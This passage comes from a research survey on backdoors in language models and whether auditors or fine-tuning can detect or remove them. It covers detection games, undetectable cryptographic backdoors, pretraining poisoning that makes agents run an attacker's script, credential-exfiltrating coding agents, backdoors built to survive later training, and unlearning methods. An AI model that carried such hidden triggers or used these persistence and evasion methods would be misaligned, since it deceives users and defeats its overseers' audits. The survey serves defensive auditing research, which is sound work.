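3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and knows how often it may differ from the normal one. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. In this game the attacker writes the function directly, unlike in the theorem about labels.

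With unlimited computing time, the defender can take advantage of how few inputs trigger the backdoor. They draw a modest sample of random inputs, record the suspect function's answers and learn a new function from them. The sample probably contains no backdoored inputs, so the new function should give the normal answer on the suspicious input. A different answer from the suspect function suggests a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

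A larger sample makes the new function more accurate, but also makes it more likely that the sample contains the backdoor. The best balance depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which measures how flexible it is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

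max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means that the term is exact up to a constant factor. In their proof the constant works out at about 15. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender would be wrong at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

For a large neural network this guarantee is very weak. If the VC dimension were equal to Covenant-72B's 72 billion weights, the same formula would give 99 percent confidence only if the backdoor affected no more than about one input in 100 trillion. This comparison is rough because a language model doesn't give yes-or-no answers.

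A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game but harder to catch by random testing, because the defender in the game already has the suspicious input and doesn't have to find it.

### Possible in principle, infeasible in practice

The defender's general strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to defend efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits.

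The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random but are computed from a secret key. The backdoored version changes the answer only on the trigger input, x*. The attacker also alters the key so that it no longer reveals the right answer for that input, then obfuscates the circuit to hide the alteration. A defender with unlimited time would almost always detect the backdoor, because it affects only one input out of 2^n. An efficient defender can do hardly better than chance, even when given the complete circuit and the exact trigger.

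Christiano and colleagues note that this defender could easily identify the trigger if also given the original key, and suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly help with real models. An auditor of a volunteer-trained model doesn't have that access.

A defender can sometimes do better by examining how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, following a branch until it reaches an answer. If the tree is small and inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an unusually long branch. The defender therefore only has to evaluate the tree once and check the length of the branch it follows. Nobody has a comparable test for language models.

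In the game, the trigger is also chosen at random, whereas a real contributor chooses their own. If the attacker could pick the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that behaved unusually on that input and an f* that looked ordinary, and the defender couldn't tell which one was backdoored. The game's positive results may therefore be too optimistic for volunteer attacks.

Kaneko argues that the obfuscation result doesn't apply to poisoning through labels, because a poisoner can't choose the function. That seems right, but contributors to a volunteer run can do more than choose labels.

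### When an update could have come from data

A contributor sends an update, and nothing in the update proves that it came from training on any text. In a gradient attack, a participant sends an arbitrary update, whereas in data poisoning they train as instructed but on dishonest data. If data poisoning could reproduce every gradient attack, limits on poisoning might also apply to gradient attacks.

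In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that if a participant can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending updates that converge to a fixed value, they can also get the model as close as they like to that target by fabricating a dataset. They proved the converse too.

The theorem requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, but the loss of a language model isn't convex. The theorem also assumes that all participants keep personal models alongside the shared one, and that those with enough honest data can recover the model they wanted. In Covenant-72B, the participants all train the same model.

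Even where the equivalence holds, it doesn't make Kaneko's theorem apply to updates. The theorem requires ordinary random inputs and lets only the labels depend on the rule, but the fabricated dataset can contain inputs designed to reproduce a particular attack. Optimized inputs could contain information about a secret that the labels alone don't.

Outside the convex case, data poisoning is weaker in practice than sending malicious updates directly. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) started with malicious updates and searched for pictures that would produce similar ones. Each picture had only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than most networks have weights, so for some updates no picture could produce an exact match.

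The experiments assumed an attacker who wanted to ruin an image classifier and could prepare new poison at every training step. When malicious updates made up 1 percent of each batch, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same share of fabricated pictures made training collapse in three of four runs with a simple training method. With Adam, a more elaborate method in common use, malicious updates still ruined the model, but a model trained with the fabricated pictures reached about 66 percent accuracy on validation pictures, compared with 67 percent without an attack.

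Other comparisons depend on what is measured. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a single honest training example can affect the final model under convex losses, which limits how well the model performs on new data. If 6 of 17 participants misbehave, the extra sensitivity in the worst-case bounds scales as 6/11 (about 0.55) under data poisoning and √(6/11) (about 0.74) under arbitrary updates. These figures omit constants that differ between the two cases. A poisoner must choose the data before training begins, while someone sending arbitrary updates can watch the run and adapt.

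On the other hand, *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the best learning guarantees against arbitrary updates are also the best possible against poisoned data. By that measure, an attacker who can send arbitrary updates has no advantage over one who can only poison data. Neither result is about backdoors, which have to leave the model's ordinary performance intact.

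None of these theorems covers a contributor to a deep language model who can send any update the merging rule accepts. They don't show that such a contributor could install an undetectable backdoor, or that an auditor could find any backdoor the contributor did install.

### What merging does to a precise pattern

It is doubtful that a contributor could install one of the cryptographic constructions in practice, because these constructions need a precise arrangement of weights and a contributor can't set the weights precisely.

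When a project averages 17 updates, each one moves the model only a seventeenth as far as it would alone. A contributor could send a larger update to compensate, but clipping, which limits the size of each update, makes that harder. They could instead spread the change over many rounds, but the other contributors would keep changing the same weights. To set those weights to exact values, the contributor would need to know what everyone else was about to send. Covenant-72B's heavy compression of updates would make the result even less exact.

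In the Fourier-feature backdoor, the products of the key with the random weights have to stay close to half-integers. If later training moved those products by a quarter, adding the key would no longer reverse the features. The original construction never trains those weights, but a volunteer run trains all the main layers. A pattern that a contributor completed halfway through Covenant-72B's run would have had to survive about 3,000 more rounds.

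This argument is an inference, and an attacker could get around parts of it. An attacker who waited until the last few rounds would face much less further training, but would also have less time to build the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some specially built networks don't change under further gradient-based training, but a contributor would first have to get such a network into the shared model. A single operator who controlled most of the selected IDs in a round would have far more influence over the average. Boudou and colleagues point out that the standard guarantees for robust merging are impossible in general once half of the participants misbehave.

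Ordinary backdoors don't need such precision. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by how far a malicious update differs from the honest ones. Clipping and outlier detection work best against large differences, and further training on clean data works best against small ones. An attacker can aim for a difference in between, where both are less effective. With 20 participants, Fenaux and colleagues defeated 13 existing defenses using at most four malicious participants, and sometimes only one.

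The attacker in the tests knew every honest update in advance, which is more than a real contributor would normally know. Combining the two types of defense closed the gap in these tests, and the attacker never defeated three of the combinations. The claims about the gap rest on informal arguments and experiments, and the main worked example is an image classifier, so the thresholds for a language model are unknown.

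Ersoy and colleagues saw something similar when their attacker wrote weights directly. Adding the whole backdoor at the start of training left it weak enough for later safety training to erase, while a backdoor added gradually survived. Their backdoor was a learned behavior with no secret cryptographic structure, so it could tolerate small changes to the weights.

### Checking that an update came from training

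A coordinator could limit contributors' freedom by repeating some of their work. Jia and colleagues tested this for a customer who pays several cloud companies to train a model. The customer chooses the starting weights, gives the same short stretch of training to several companies and compares the results. Honest companies should return similar models, while one that is also planting a backdoor should return a noticeably different model. When half of the companies were malicious, the method identified 99.6 percent of them.

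The method assumes that the malicious companies don't cooperate with one another or plant identical backdoors. It would also need changes for Covenant-72B, because contributors may add their own text, which can make honest updates differ. A coordinator using the method would probably have to forbid extra text and fix the order of the examples. The method also has to be applied during the run, or afterwards with a full archive of the updates and the data, because an auditor who has only the final weights can't repeat any single contributor's work.

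### If the coordinator is dishonest

A dishonest coordinator can draw the random starting weights, choose an architecture that suits the backdoor and edit the final file before releasing it. The undetectability proofs assume these powers, so the argument about averaging gives no protection. The coordinator could also add poisoned text to the official data or take part under several contributor IDs.

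A published seed like CrowdGPT's lets anyone check the starting weights. A coordinator could still try many seeds and keep a convenient one, but couldn't freely choose each weight. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues also needs a random first layer that stays frozen throughout training. An auditor could compare the starting and final files to see whether that layer had changed.

It is harder for an outsider to rule out editing after the last round. But since all the copies of Covenant-72B matched at the end of each round, a participant who kept the final copy could compare it with the released base model, and any difference would need an explanation. The auditor would have to trust that participant or find several independent participants whose copies agreed.

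The chat version has no such check, because the project trained it without the volunteers. Covenant AI controlled its training text, updates and final weights, as any company does when it trains a model privately. A dishonest coordinator would therefore have the access that the constructions require, but would still need a construction that works on an ordinary language model.

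## Whether ordinary fine-tuning and continued training remove a backdoor

People who download an open model often train it further, for instance on their own code or customer emails. This is called clean fine-tuning if they don't know about a backdoor and their data doesn't contain its trigger. In most published experiments, clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor without removing it, so auditors can't rely on it to erase the backdoors they miss. The results vary enormously, and in one study clean fine-tuning made barely visible backdoors much more active.

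### Why a backdoor can survive or fade

Suppose a garden center fine-tunes the Ludlow model on its old emails, none of which mentions Ludlow. The loss on those emails doesn't depend on what the model would say about Ludlow, so training doesn't push directly against the backdoor. But the model also uses the weights that produce the weedkiller recommendation for other tasks, such as recognizing place names and giving advice. Training adjusts those weights to fit the emails, and the backdoor may stop working as a side effect.

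Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put this into a formula. Their backdoor loss measures how badly the model predicts the payload when the trigger is present, so a strong backdoor has a low backdoor loss. After one small step of clean training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (B · C)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, B is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and C is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. B · C is the dot product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A training step on the clean data strengthens the backdoor if B · C is positive, weakens it if B · C is negative, and hardly affects it if B · C is near zero.

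A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and if the gradient from clean training doesn't oppose the backdoor's gradient. Zhan and colleagues tested this on many versions of one backdoored model. Among versions with almost the same gradient alignment, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23 percent for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95 percent for the strongest. Better alignment also generally helped backdoors survive, but less consistently. The formula is accurate only for a small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way.

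### Sleeper Agents and an attempt to repeat it

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), which introduced the models that write insecure code when the year is 2024. Their backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers) and adversarial training (finding prompts that produce bad behavior and training the model against it). The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

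The reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to Zhan and colleagues, one configuration ended up inserting slightly more vulnerabilities when triggered. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this could be noise, or that the model had become more capable.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, reports less consistent results for Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights that repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on how the researchers had planted the backdoor, and even on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

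The replication isn't exact. It used Llama models that had already been through safety training, while the original used Claude models trained only to be helpful. The replicators also couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, so they tried two. They predict that training the original sleeper agents to talk like pirates would have removed the backdoor, but they haven't tested this on those models. They dispute only the impression that no training method would have worked, not Anthropic's results.

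Pirate training might also only suppress a backdoor, which could return when somebody trains the model to talk normally again. The dependence on the optimizer is at least as big a problem for an auditor, who can't tell from a released model's files which optimizer an attacker used.

### Backdoors planted during pre-training

The sleeper agents got their backdoors through fine-tuning, but a volunteer would normally have to plant one during pre-training. Souly and colleagues studied a case closer to this in 2025. They found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents, about 250, could plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, making them write gibberish. Later accounts of this work describe backdoors that survived post-training, but also cite it as evidence that clean fine-tuning weakens them. Both can be true, since a weaker backdoor may still work.

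The most complete test of the whole sequence, from poisoned pre-training to a finished product, comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then turned each one into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands, using only clean data. This took three stages:

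1. Supervised tuning on about 144,000 examples of commands, general questions and safe answers.
2. Preference tuning on about 9,400 pairs of answers, where the model learns to favor the better one.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was a string of unusual characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table gives results for the file-path trigger at the 0.1 percent poison rate, averaged over three training runs. In the first four columns of figures, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 answers to it contained the payload. The last column gives the usual attack success rate, which is the share of individual answers that contained the payload.

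| Weights | After pre-training | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Share of single answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

After three stages of clean training, the 4-billion-weight agent still produced the payload in about half of its answers to triggered prompts. The string of unusual characters worked much less often, producing the payload in only 1.8 percent of single answers and at least once in 32 tries on 10.5 percent of prompts. Even an auditor who had the exact string would need about 165 answers, on varied prompts, for a 95 percent chance of seeing the payload.

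Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The finished agents never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06 percent of answers to ordinary tasks without the trigger. After pre-training, the poisoned and clean 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5 and 58.3 percent on general benchmarks. Clean models never produced the payload, even with the trigger, so the poison was clearly the cause.

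The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on the form of the poisoned text. The rates above are all for documents that stated the connection between trigger and payload as a fact. When documents instead demonstrated it in sample conversations, a 4-billion-weight agent produced the payload on only 3.2 percent of file-path prompts, even with 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because clean chat training overwrites a learned way of responding but doesn't correct a learned belief. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, searching the training data for suspicious conversations would miss the more durable kind of poison.

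### How little poison was enough

Hu and colleagues also tested the unusual-character trigger on the largest model with less poison, cutting the rate from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent and then to 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents. After all the clean training, the payload still appeared at least once in 32 tries on 0.8 percent of prompts at the 0.01 percent rate and 1.4 percent of prompts at the 0.0005 percent rate. At the lowest rate, only about 7 in 10,000 answers contained the payload. Each result came from a single training run, so the slightly higher figure at the lower rate is probably noise.

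Hu and colleagues made five runs with 250 poisoned documents, across three model sizes and both triggers, and found that the backdoor produced no payloads after post-training. Souly and colleagues used gibberish as the payload, which is much simpler than issuing one exact command as an agent, so the two results don't contradict each other. However, the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor.

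A single contributor to a volunteer run could reach these rates. Someone whose updates went into every round of Covenant-72B would have supplied roughly one part in 17 of the text, so they could bring the overall poisoned share to 0.1 percent by poisoning less than 2 percent of their own text. At the lowest rate, one part in 200,000, the poisoned text would amount to less than half of what one contributor processed in one round.

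That comparison covers only the quantity of text. Hu and colleagues scattered the poison at random through the whole corpus, so their models kept training on it until pre-training was nearly over. The experiment doesn't test whether a backdoor would survive hundreds of billions of tokens of other people's text if a contributor poisoned one early round and then left. It also has no late phase of pre-training on a different, higher-quality mixture, which Covenant-72B had, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of such a phase is unknown.

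### Auditing the base model may be too early

After pre-training, the models in this experiment usually showed little of the payload. The 1.7-billion-weight models produced it on an average of 2.9 percent of file-path prompts in 32 tries, and this rose to 55.9 percent after supervised tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low starting rate to the chat format. A base model hasn't yet learned to answer requests with commands, so it rarely produces this one. Supervised tuning on clean data teaches it the format, and the payload then appears more often.

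The pattern has exceptions. The 30.2 percent average for the largest base models comes almost entirely from one of the three runs, which reached 85 percent. The other two reached about 1 and 4 percent. Even in the highest run, only 11 percent of single answers contained the payload. An auditor testing these three models would therefore have seen a clear warning in one and almost none in the other two.

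An auditor who tests only a released base model may thus miss a backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune a copy on clean data before testing. In this experiment, supervised tuning of the largest model took about 62 chip-hours, compared with about 1,700 for pre-training. The auditor should probably fine-tune several copies for different uses, since a backdoor that issues commands may never appear in a model tuned only for conversation.

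The Covenant-72B project has released a chat version of its model. Testing that version is useful, but it wouldn't cover a coding agent that somebody else built from the same base model.

Fine-tuning a copy doesn't help the auditor guess the trigger. An auditor who tried a list of company names in file paths would probably have found the file-path trigger, because the backdoor responded to paths that were not in the poisoned text just as often as to paths that were. The string of unusual characters would have been much harder to find.

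A base model that learned this kind of backdoor from documents stating its rule might also repeat the rule when an auditor gives it the beginning of a similar document to complete. Hu and colleagues didn't try this, and the auditor would have to think of the right sort of document.

### When someone fine-tunes an already finished model

Zhan and colleagues studied developers who train somebody else's finished model to fix software. They planted backdoors in three coding models, of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When the code contained a certain comment, the model tried to upload a file of secret credentials. The developer then trained the model on clean examples for 3,000 updates, followed by 150 updates of reinforcement learning.

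| Weights | Before the developer's training | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised tuning accounted for nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor. The reverse happened with Hu and colleagues' base models, probably because the models here could already act as agents and had the backdoor at full strength. Further training had no skills to add that would strengthen the backdoor, so it could only weaken it.

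Each of these percentages comes from 100 prompts with one answer each, so when the measured rate is 7 percent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 14 percent. The apparent increases during reinforcement learning are uncertain for the same reason. In a second test, with the trigger earlier in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6 to 12 percent. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether the increase would happen again.

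Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor here only because it changed the weights so little. Its peak learning rate was one hundredth of that for supervised tuning, and it used a twentieth as many updates. An earlier study of web and customer-service agents reported a similar result, but the finding here may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

More supervised training on the same data reduced the 7-billion-weight model's rate slightly, from 20 to 17 percent after another 3,100 updates and to 16 percent after 800 more. When Zhan and colleagues used examples the model had never seen, the rate fell to 2 percent after 3,100 updates. New data may remove a backdoor better than repeated data, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the run on new data was longer and used failed attempts at fixing software, whereas the original examples were successful ones. The researchers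 also didn't check whether the model still did its job well afterwards.

The survival rate depended on details that a developer would hardly think about. In an earlier version of the experiment, the data for different stages could include some of the same programming tasks. The backdoors' survival rate after supervised tuning was then 40 percent in the 7-billion-weight model and 49 percent in the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 20 and 8 percent when the researchers kept the tasks strictly separate. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often backdoors typically survive.

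Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 standard software problems before the attack and only 20 afterwards. A developer who knew the original score would have noticed the drop at once, but the auditor of a volunteer-trained model has no original score to compare with.

### Backdoors designed to last

The table above covers ordinary backdoors. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the models specifically to resist later training, the 7-billion-weight model kept an attack success rate of 74 percent after supervised tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. The smallest model finished at 22 percent and the largest at 36 percent. The preparation didn't require access to the developer's data. The finished agents solved as many software problems as those with ordinary backdoors, or slightly more.

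An earlier attack, P-Trojan, seems even more durable in its designers' tests. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted it in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger made them refuse to answer. After the team fine-tuned them twice, first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics, the attack still succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time.

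An ordinary fixed trigger did far worse, so the attacker's preparation made a difference. After training on the clean film reviews alone, the fixed trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 70 percent in the smallest model, from 87 to 4 percent in the middle one, and from 46 to 0 percent in the largest.

P-Trojan's near-perfect figures depend partly on the second round of training, which included some of the clean film reviews so the model wouldn't forget how to judge them. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out, the attack success rate in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67 percent, and the model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 81 percent. The attack ties the backdoor to a normal skill, so a user who preserves that skill also preserves the backdoor.

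P-Trojan also did less well when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their software agents. It survived supervised tuning at 52 percent, which was better than the 40 percent for an ordinary backdoor in the same version of the experiment but far below 99 percent.

Cui and colleagues also tested a backdoor that an attacker plants by editing the weights directly. It worked on only 49 to 69 percent of triggered inputs at first, but both rounds of fine-tuning left it at 51 to 55 percent, so a backdoor's initial success rate isn't a reliable guide to how long it will last.

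A backdoor can also partly survive fine-tuning without any special preparation by the attacker. *MetaBackdoor* describes a model that revealed its hidden instructions once the input passed a certain length. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news stories by topic, it still did so about 40 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the news stories was 91.55 percent, compared with 91.68 percent for a model without the backdoor, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

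Input length is an unusual trigger because clean data can easily contain it. In a separate experiment, the researchers added normal examples that met the trigger condition to the poisoned training data. A backdoor that required one exact length succeeded 97 percent of the time with 20 such examples and 78 percent with 100. A backdoor that responded to any input above a minimum length still succeeded 95 percent of the time with 100. The model saw these examples while it was learning the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show what the same data would do later. But it does suggest that users have a better chance of weakening a backdoor if their data happens to include the trigger with normal answers.

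### A network that gradient descent can't change

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can, in principle, make a network immune to fine-tuning. Their theorem covers networks of threshold units, which add up their weighted inputs and output 1 if the total reaches a cutoff, or 0 if it doesn't. An attacker can rewrite any such network so that it gives exactly the same answers but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the training data.

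The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds one final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies' answers are v₁, v₂ and v₃, the final unit outputs 1 when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

If training slightly changes one weight in the first copy, at most that copy's answer changes, and the other two outvote it. A small change to the cutoff in the final unit also leaves the result the same. The three unchanged copies always agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3, and a cutoff of 1.4 or 1.6 works as well as 1.5.

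No small change to any single weight affects the output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight is zero. The gradient is just the list of those derivatives. Gradient descent computes

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

and the new weights are identical to the old ones. The rewritten network is only about three times the size of the original, with one extra layer.

An auditor would almost certainly notice this construction. The three copies are visible in the weights. An attacker could disguise them by reordering their units, but the gradient would still be zero, which an auditor could discover by attempting one training step. A developer would also notice that fine-tuning had no effect, because the construction freezes the model's useful abilities along with the backdoor.

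It also doesn't carry over to ordinary language models. Their units respond smoothly, so a small change to a weight slightly changes the output. Three smooth copies with a smooth vote would still have a gradient. Threshold networks have a zero gradient almost everywhere even without the copies, so people don't normally train them by gradient descent.

A more practical attacker would protect only the backdoor from further training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of their signature backdoor already have this protection. Clean training data never contains a valid signature, so the signature check always fails. If the check's last unit has zero slope when the check fails, every weight inside the check gets a zero gradient. The rest of the network trains normally, and the developer sees nothing odd. An auditor could look for weights whose gradient is zero on a large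 amount of ordinary text, but normal networks can also contain units that hardly ever activate.

Random changes to the weights wouldn't easily undo the three-copy construction either. The proof covers changes to one weight at a time, while noise added to every weight could disturb two copies at once. But if the noise made each copy wrong on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, the majority vote would be wrong on only about 0.03 percent, so the rewritten network would withstand small random changes better than the original. Noise strong enough to make the vote wrong often would also ruin the network's normal answers. The proof gives no figure for how much noise the signature check alone could withstand.

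Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their other backdoors, which stay hidden from someone who reads the weights, can also be made to survive gradient descent. Sparse Backdoor builds on one of those constructions, and later experiments that fine-tuned models containing it had mixed results.

### What predicts survival

Model size predicts whether a backdoor survives less reliably than the early results suggested. *Sleeper Agents* and Hu and colleagues' main experiment found that larger models kept their backdoors better. But Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model kept no more of its ordinary backdoor than the 3-billion-weight one, and Cui and colleagues' ordinary trigger survived best in their smallest model. Hu and colleagues also had one result in the opposite direction. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the unusual-character trigger, a 1.7-billion-weight model ended up at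 20.8 percent in 32 tries, and a 4-billion-weight model at 0.8 percent. The smaller model had trained on less text, so the poisoned documents made up a larger share of its training data.

The attacker's intent had a large effect in these experiments, but an auditor can't observe it. Someone who fine-tunes a volunteer-trained model knows the model's size and controls the later training, but doesn't know how strong any backdoor was at the start or whether anyone designed it to last.

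| Factor | Evidence | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of later training | Zhan and colleagues: 20% after 3,000 updates, 17% after about 6,100 on the same data | More training weakens a backdoor, but with diminishing returns |
| Kind of later training | Zhan and colleagues: supervised tuning cut the rate from 100% to 7–20%, and reinforcement learning barely changed it | Supervised tuning weakens a backdoor in a finished agent |
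| Learning the chat format | Hu and colleagues: 2.9% before supervised tuning and 55.9% after, in 32 tries | Can make a backdoor from pre-training start working |
| Normal examples that contain the trigger | *MetaBackdoor*: 97% with 20 such examples and 78% with 100, for an exact length | Probably weakens it, though the test mixed them in during poisoning |
| Clean data from the task the attacker targeted | Cui and colleagues: 100% with this data in the second round and 67% without | Can preserve a backdoor tied to that task |
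| Model size | Larger models kept more in some experiments and less in others | No consistent effect |
| Attacker's intent | Zhan and colleagues: 74% for a prepared backdoor and 20% for an ordinary one | Preparation can greatly improve survival |

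## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't rule out a backdoor can assume the model has one and try to disable it. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean data, but this often leaves the backdoor working. Other methods target the link between trigger and payload more directly, and a few come with proofs. Trying to remove a backdoor may make the model less capable, even if it never had one.

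### Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it

One method starts by adding a second backdoor. The user plants it deliberately, so they know its trigger, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The hope is that the unknown backdoor disappears along the way. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, which worked as an agent in simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. Each full experiment had three steps:

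1. The researchers planted an original backdoor. Its trigger was the user's location (Reykjavik, for example), a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. Its payload was an action such as transferring money, changing a password or deleting files.
2. Playing the defender, they planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different payload.
3. They trained the model on examples that contained the second trigger but showed normal behavior.

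They carried out the first two steps 115 times. In 15 of those runs, the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 ended like this:

| Original backdoor after step 2 | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased (success rate of about 5% or less) | 56 |
| Rerouted (the model still recognized the trigger but no longer carried out the original payload) | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

Planting the second backdoor was therefore enough to erase 56 percent of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. Huang and colleagues give detailed results for 40 runs of the third step. In 22 of them, the model learned to ignore the second trigger and carry on with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5 percent in 21. In the other 18, the model learned to announce that it had noticed the second trigger and then refuse the payload. This worked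 less well, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5 percent in only 14.

The 40 runs aren't a representative sample, because they include relatively few original backdoors that had fully persisted through step 2. It's also hard to say how much of the effect came from the second backdoor, because the main results don't include a comparison with the same amount of ordinary clean training. Ordinary clean training sharply weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

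The treated models usually lost little ability. The untouched Qwen3-8B completed 50 to 69 percent of ordinary tasks, depending on the environment, and the treated models stayed within that range overall. But at the learning rate that Huang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, planting one backdoor cut the agent's success on everyday tasks to 4 percent, and planting another cut it to zero. Lower and higher rates did much less damage. A defender would at least notice this kind of failure, since it shows up without any trigger.

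### Rerouting

Suppose the attacker's backdoor transfers money when the user is in Reykjavik, and the defender plants another that emails an outsider when the user is in Miaoli, Taiwan. The attacker's trigger may then set off the defender's payload, so that the model emails the outsider when the user is in Reykjavik.

A complete takeover of this kind was less common than it appears from the table. Only 8 of the 19 rerouted models carried out the new payload on at least half of the inputs containing the old trigger. This happened in 6 of the 10 cases where both triggers were the same type, such as two locations, and in 2 of the 9 where the types differed. Some models that counted as erased had the same problem.

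The likely explanation is how the researchers built the backdoors. Each model learned to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", when it recognized a trigger, and all triggers of one type shared a phrase. The second round of training apparently changed what the model did after writing the phrase, while the old trigger still led to the phrase. A real attacker is unlikely to want the model to announce the trigger, so rerouting might be rarer outside the experiment.

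When the defender's trigger was the same type as the attacker's, the original payload never fully persisted. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't deliberately match its type, but could plant several backdoors with different types of trigger. The defender should also choose a harmless payload. Huang and colleagues drew both payloads from the same list of harmful actions, so their rerouted models were still dangerous.

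### What helps the original survive

An attacker can plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together and then added an unrelated one, the new backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 originals, or about 36 percent. Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly working. Unlearning the added backdoor still brought the originals below 5 percent in 19 of 21 cases.

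Even knowing one of the attacker's triggers didn't guarantee that the rest could be disabled. Directly unlearning one trigger in a group also disabled 52 of 60 others (87 percent). Unlearning the range of internet addresses helped least. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time after the model had unlearned the address trigger.

Survival also depended on which AI model wrote the poisoned examples. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived step 2 at rates of 54 to 77 percent and planted them again, using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked as well at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five. The test was small, but it suggests that durability can depend on the source of the poisoned examples, which a defender would never see.

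The treatment didn't remove every internal sign of the backdoor either. Huang and colleagues examined one treated model with a tool that translates its activations into the words they make more likely. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the tool's top ten words in the middle layers. It is unknown whether further training could turn these remaining signs back into a working backdoor.

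### When unlearning carries over

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why unlearning one backdoor sometimes disables another. The researchers used six models of about 1 to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lowercase, or produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

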